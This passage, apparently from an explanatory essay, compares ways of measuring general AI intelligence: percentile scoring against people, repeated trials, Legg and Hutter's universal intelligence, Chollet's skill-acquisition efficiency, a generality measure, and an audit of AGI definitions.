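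Item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues suggest as a better way to combine results, doesn't necessarily reveal a missing ability. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, estimates a test-taker's ability only from how many questions they got right, not which ones. Failing ten questions that everyone else can answer therefore lowers the estimate as much as failing ten that hardly anyone can. More complex versions weight the questions differently, but testers can't estimate how easy a question is if everyone in the sample passes it. They would have to check for themselves whether a system that passes the hard questions is failing the easy ones.

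### Ties, pass marks and repeated trials

One fix is to count each tie as half a win. In the sample of 1,000 adults, the perfect system then gets 3% for the people it beats and half of 97% for those it ties with, for a total of 51.5%. That is a sensible percentile rank for a system that does as well as nearly everybody.

| System | Questions right | Percentile | Percentile with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
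| No mistakes | 100% | 3 | 51.5 |
| One mistake | 98% | 1 | 2 |
| Every answer wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |

But under the repaired percentile, a system that makes one mistake still scores almost as low as one that fails completely. The repaired percentile also makes DeepMind's most demanding profile, the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, impossible to reach if a faculty consists mainly of tasks like this.

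When a system scores lower than every person tested, the share of correct answers is more informative than a percentile. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a test of 85 visual questions, some of which involve counting regions or shapes in a picture. Three people scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. A percentile would put both models at zero, along with an imaginary system that got 79 questions right (92.9%), because all three would score lower than every person. The absolute scores show that GPT-5.5 is far below human performance and that the imaginary system is close to it. Three people are too few to give a reliable percentile, but their scores are enough to show that the questions are answerable.

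Testers could set a pass mark at, say, 95% and report how far each system falls short. Many tasks in the ten-domain definition already have such a mark, but the AGI Score doesn't record the shortfall. Choosing the mark still requires data on people, because with a mark of 100%, a person would fail for a single misclick.

Another option is to tie the scale to how many people can do a task. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose giving each question a level:

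level = −log(share of the world's population who would succeed)

With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. A system doesn't have to outperform anyone to score on this scale, so it gets credit for level 0 if it answers questions that everyone can answer. But the scale is designed to compare performance on rare abilities. A question that 97% of people can answer is at level 0.01 and one that half of them can answer is at level 0.30, so all common abilities fit below level 1. The levels also depend on a language model's estimate of how the world's population would do, based on results from narrower groups such as schoolchildren.

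Repeated trials can show whether a mistake is a random slip or a sign of a missing ability. Humanity's First Exam uses them to measure consistency, but a consistency score alone can favor a system that lacks an ability. For example, two systems might each get 97 of 100 easy questions right. The first slips at random, while the second lacks some ability and always fails the same three questions. The first system would get about 89 questions right in all four of four runs, and the second would get 97. To find the missing ability, testers need to count the questions that a system fails in every run, which would be three for the second system and almost certainly none for the first.

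Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports on several models that answered questions from the American law school admission test five times each. It calls the leading models' mistakes deterministic, and on one official test they did repeat the same few wrong answers in all five attempts. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, however, most of GPT-5's roughly 28 mistakes were slips, since taking its most common answer instead of its first corrected 18 of them.

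*BrainBench* (2026) found clearer signs of a gap using 100 questions written to be trivially easy for people. Eight models from the Claude and GPT families took the test several times, and all of them got the same three questions wrong every time. The benchmark has no formal human baseline, so nobody has checked that people find those three as easy as its designers intended.

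## Definitions that do not start from human tests

A machine can pass a test based on a list of human abilities while lacking something every adult has, or fail it despite being generally intelligent in a way that no person is. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a wolf-like creature called a tine is only about as clever as a wolf, but four or five tines, exchanging thoughts through high-pitched sound, form one person who can talk with a human. One critic of the ten-domain definition imagines an AI system built this way, from four parts that are stupid on their own. The critic expects it to fail because banning outside tools means treating a mind as a single unit in one place.

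A grader could avoid this by counting the whole pack as the system, although the dispute over notebooks and search tools shows how hard it can be to say where a system ends. The critic also asks whether the definition means that all AGIs would score 100% or only that some would. The pack is a counterexample only if the definition covers all AGIs, as definitions normally do. If it covers only some, people could live for a century alongside obvious AGIs that don't meet it.

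Requiring human senses causes a similar problem. A brilliant system that handled only text would get an AGI Score of 70% at most, because the other points depend on images or sound. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that didn't depend on any particular senses. They note that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. A test that used only pictures would therefore underestimate rats' ability to learn.

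The same objection applies to the points for speed, since a system that solved every problem but took an hour over each would lose those points. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet objects to timing for the opposite reason, that fast reactions give machines an unfair advantage unrelated to intelligence. He would also drop reading and writing, because a system that learns efficiently should be able to acquire them, and would use psychologists' lists of abilities only as inspiration.

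### People as the only agreed example

Chollet still thinks researchers have to measure machines against people. He wrote in 2019 that humans, and possibly some other animals, were the only known systems that could handle entirely new tasks across a wide range. He also relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. One method can therefore be better than another only for some range of problems. Someone has to choose that range, and Chollet chooses the problems that matter to people.

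In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a factor analyst would find a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People can quickly find a nearly optimal shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

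This is a good argument for testing machines on tasks that matter to people, but a weaker one for requiring the abilities people use to do them, because a machine might do the same tasks in another way.

Even a researcher who takes people as the model may see no use for g. In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) report that Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel dismissed any connection between g and AGI research in 2007, on the grounds that AI projects have little interest in describing human psychology. Serpico and Frixione call this dismissal "premature" because some projects try to copy how the brain works.

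Their answer depends on what a project is trying to copy. If the goal is only human-like behaviour, they think that g, as measured by IQ tests, might help to assess the result. If the goal is to reproduce the mechanisms of human thought, they doubt that g is one of them. Studies linking g to features of the brain often fail to replicate, and separate mental processes that strengthen one another as a child develops could produce the correlations attributed to g. Engineers who built a single general-purpose mechanism to imitate g might therefore be copying something that doesn't exist.

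Wang and Goertzel's conclusion seems right for the narrower purpose of defining AGI, because g describes a population and not any one machine.

Three other definitions are not based on factor analysis. One way to compare them is to imagine a system that outperforms people at everything except tasks that depend on object permanence, such as keeping track of a ball that rolls behind a wall.

### Reward across all computable environments

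Legg and Hutter compared about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter use rewards, as an animal trainer uses food, because a tester can't assume that every agent understands instructions. They admit that this method doesn't distinguish an agent that can't do the task from one that hasn't worked out what the task is.

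Their measure, universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its universal intelligence.
- **μ** is one environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited.
- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance.
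- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. They point out that Raven's matrices already reward this preference, since the right answer continues the simplest pattern that explains the figures. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score.

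Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not list abilities or compare agents with people. They regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, and allow that abilities humans lack could also produce it. An agent made of simple parts would score as high as any other agent that earned the same rewards.

The system without object permanence would lose reward wherever something goes out of sight and matters later, so its score would be lower. The difference could be tiny, though. Suppose that the total reward in any environment is at most 1, and that one environment is a game in which a ball is hidden under one of two cups. If the game's shortest program is 10 bits long, failing the game lowers the score by at most about 0.001, or by about a billionth at most if the program is 30 bits long. The problem also couldn't be identified from the score alone, because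 playing slightly worse everywhere could lower it by the same amount.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A language with a built-in command for hiding objects might need 10 bits for the ball game where another needs 30, and failing the game would then lower the score about a million times more under the first language. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls this choice "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter suggested picking the machine with the fewest internal states, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). That rule would determine the choice, but there is no obvious reason why the smallest machine should give the right weight to hidden objects.

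*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) raises another objection, that the simplest problems get a very high weight. A realistic kitchen takes a long program to describe, so success in any one kitchen would hardly affect the score.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly either. A tester would have to find the shortest program for each environment, which means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the definition isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can produce quickly. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests a complexity measure that accounts for running time. Either change would make the calculation more feasible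 but would also change which environments count most.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet thinks skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. The program OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to win.

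Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. For a required level of skill, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × Σ p(C) × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- **Value** is how much the tester cares about the task, and **skill** is the level that counts as solving it.
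- **C** is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and **p(C)** is the probability that the system's training takes that course.
- **Difficulty** is the share of the shortest adequate solution that is still missing after combining what the system started with and the simplest program that did perfectly in training.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contained at the start.
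- **Experience** is the relevant new information it receives in training, as a fraction of the solution's length.

Suppose that the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A system starts with 200 of them, training supplies another 300, and it has to work out the remaining 500. Difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. A system that needs the same lesson several times might accumulate 800 bits of experience, which would halve the result to 0.5.

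A fair comparison requires machines and people to start with similar knowledge. Chollet takes his list of what people start with from core knowledge theory, which comes from research on child development. The theory proposes four kinds of innate knowledge:

- **Objects.** They hold together, continue to exist and affect one another only by contact.
- **Agents.** Some things have goals and act efficiently to achieve them.
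- **Numbers.** People can compare, add and subtract small quantities.
- **Space.** People understand distance, direction, and whether one thing is inside another.

Chollet's definition does not rely on how cognitive abilities differ between people, but his test depends on a list of human abilities that nearly everyone shares, such as object permanence. He acknowledges that psychologists haven't settled exactly which abilities belong on the list.

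He put the idea into practice in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the original version of the ARC-AGI coloured-grid puzzles. The test-taker has three attempts to get every square of the answer right. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols such as arrows. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one, and a test-taker who already thinks of the coloured squares as objects can solve it more easily. ARC doesn't score the four kinds of knowledge separately, so a failure doesn't show which one was missing.

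Whether the formula would reveal a lack of object permanence depends on which tasks the tester averages over. Chollet defines a system's scope as the valuable tasks it can learn. Averaging over only those would hide the gap, because it would leave out tasks that require tracking hidden objects. If the tester used the tasks a typical person can learn, the ones that require tracking hidden objects would each contribute zero. Chollet says that a comparison with human intelligence makes sense only if the machine and a typical person can learn the same tasks. A tester who followed this advice would first need a list of the tasks people can learn, but should then notice the gap before calculating anything.

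The formula would also give a low score to a machine that could do every task on its first day, because it would have almost nothing left to learn. We could therefore infer nothing about hidden objects from a low score.

This definition has practical problems similar to those of universal intelligence, since difficulty, priors and experience all depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet concedes that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which is hard to do with a language model trained on much of the web. The value of each task is also a matter of judgement. He offers the definition as a useful guide for research and says that other definitions may be valid too.

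### Generality without a population

A measure published in 2021 separates how general a system is from how capable it is. A specialist system may solve very hard problems of one kind, while a simple assistant may do every easy task but nothing harder. The measure's developers want to keep the very easy questions that test makers normally discard, because failing them is evidence that a system isn't general.

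The calculation starts with a difficulty for each task, such as the size of a maze. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves, then

- **capability** is the area under ψ(h), written Ψ
- **average difficulty**, written H, is the mean difficulty of the tasks the system solves, with every level of difficulty counted equally
- **spread** is √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))
- **generality** is 1 / spread

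A system's capability and generality can be calculated without using the scores of other systems or people. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it has a capability of 5, and the tasks it solves have an average difficulty of 2.5. Its spread is zero, which makes its generality infinite. A system that solves a random half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 also has a capability of 5, but the tasks it solves have an average difficulty of 5. Its spread is therefore 5 and its generality is 0.2.

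This measure is the best of the three at exposing the missing ability, if the tests cover that ability. Suppose the system solves everything up to difficulty 10 except tasks with hidden objects, which make up a tenth of the tasks below difficulty 1. The table compares it with two other systems of equal capability.

| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 | Infinite |
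| Fails a tenth of tasks between 9 and 10 | 9.9 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Fails a tenth of tasks between 0 and 1 | 9.9 | 1.37 | 0.73 |

Failing easy tasks reduces generality much more than failing the same share of hard ones. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on a test of continuing letter series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but missed easy ones with other patterns. These programs had high capability but were less general than most of the people.

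The result depends heavily on how testers measure difficulty. Tracking a hidden ball in a realistic video is easy for people but may take a lot of computation. If testers measured difficulty by computation, the task might count as hard, and failing it would barely lower the system's measured generality. If they measured it by how many people succeed, the task would count as easy, but the measure would again depend on a human population.

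The choice of difficulty measure also affects real results. Among 419 programs that sorted 150 flowers into three species, the most capable was a neural network by one of two measures and a linear discriminant, a much simpler statistical method, by the other.

Testers also have to choose the tasks. If none of them involves a hidden object, the imaginary system solves everything up to difficulty 10 and its generality is infinite.

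### An audit of AGI definitions

Someone choosing between definitions may care about more than missing abilities. In June 2026 J. E. Aguilera Briones published a framework for deciding whether a definition could settle public disputes about the arrival of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates five families of definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Operationalizability.** Can competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
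- **Generality.** Does the definition require breadth across areas fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions?
- **Autonomy.** Does it state whether a system must set its own goals?
- **Reference standard.** Does it specify what a system has to match, such as an average adult or an expert?
- **Stability.** Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

| Family | Operationalizability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability |
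|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing human workers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill acquisition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The ten-domain definition represents the psychometric family, and Chollet's represents skill acquisition. Every example in the table compares machines with people in some way, so the audit doesn't show how Legg and Hutter's measure would rate. A sixth position, that AGI neither has nor needs a single shared definition, is rated low for operationalizability and isn't rated on any other criterion.

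The psychometric family does well because its standard is the well-educated adult and its domains are fixed in advance, so a developer can't pick only the tasks that suit its system. It gets a partial rating for autonomy because it doesn't specify whether performance in response to prompts is enough. It also gets a partial rating for stability, because the adaptation of human tests, the weights and the rules about memory can still change.

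A separate audit of governance covers who wrote a definition, who benefits from the result, who certifies that a system has passed, who can check or appeal, and who can revise the rules. Aguilera Briones considers it an advantage of the psychometric definitions that CHC theory existed before anyone used it to judge AI. But he notes that the choices made in applying it to AI, including who certifies a result, still need disclosure.

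The high rating for operationalizability looks generous, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different scores. Aguilera Briones cautions that this rating covers only whether a test procedure is repeatable, not whether the test is valid for machines. A definition could also be rated high for generality and still omit an ability that everyone shares. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and rated them alone, and says independent raters still need to try the framework.
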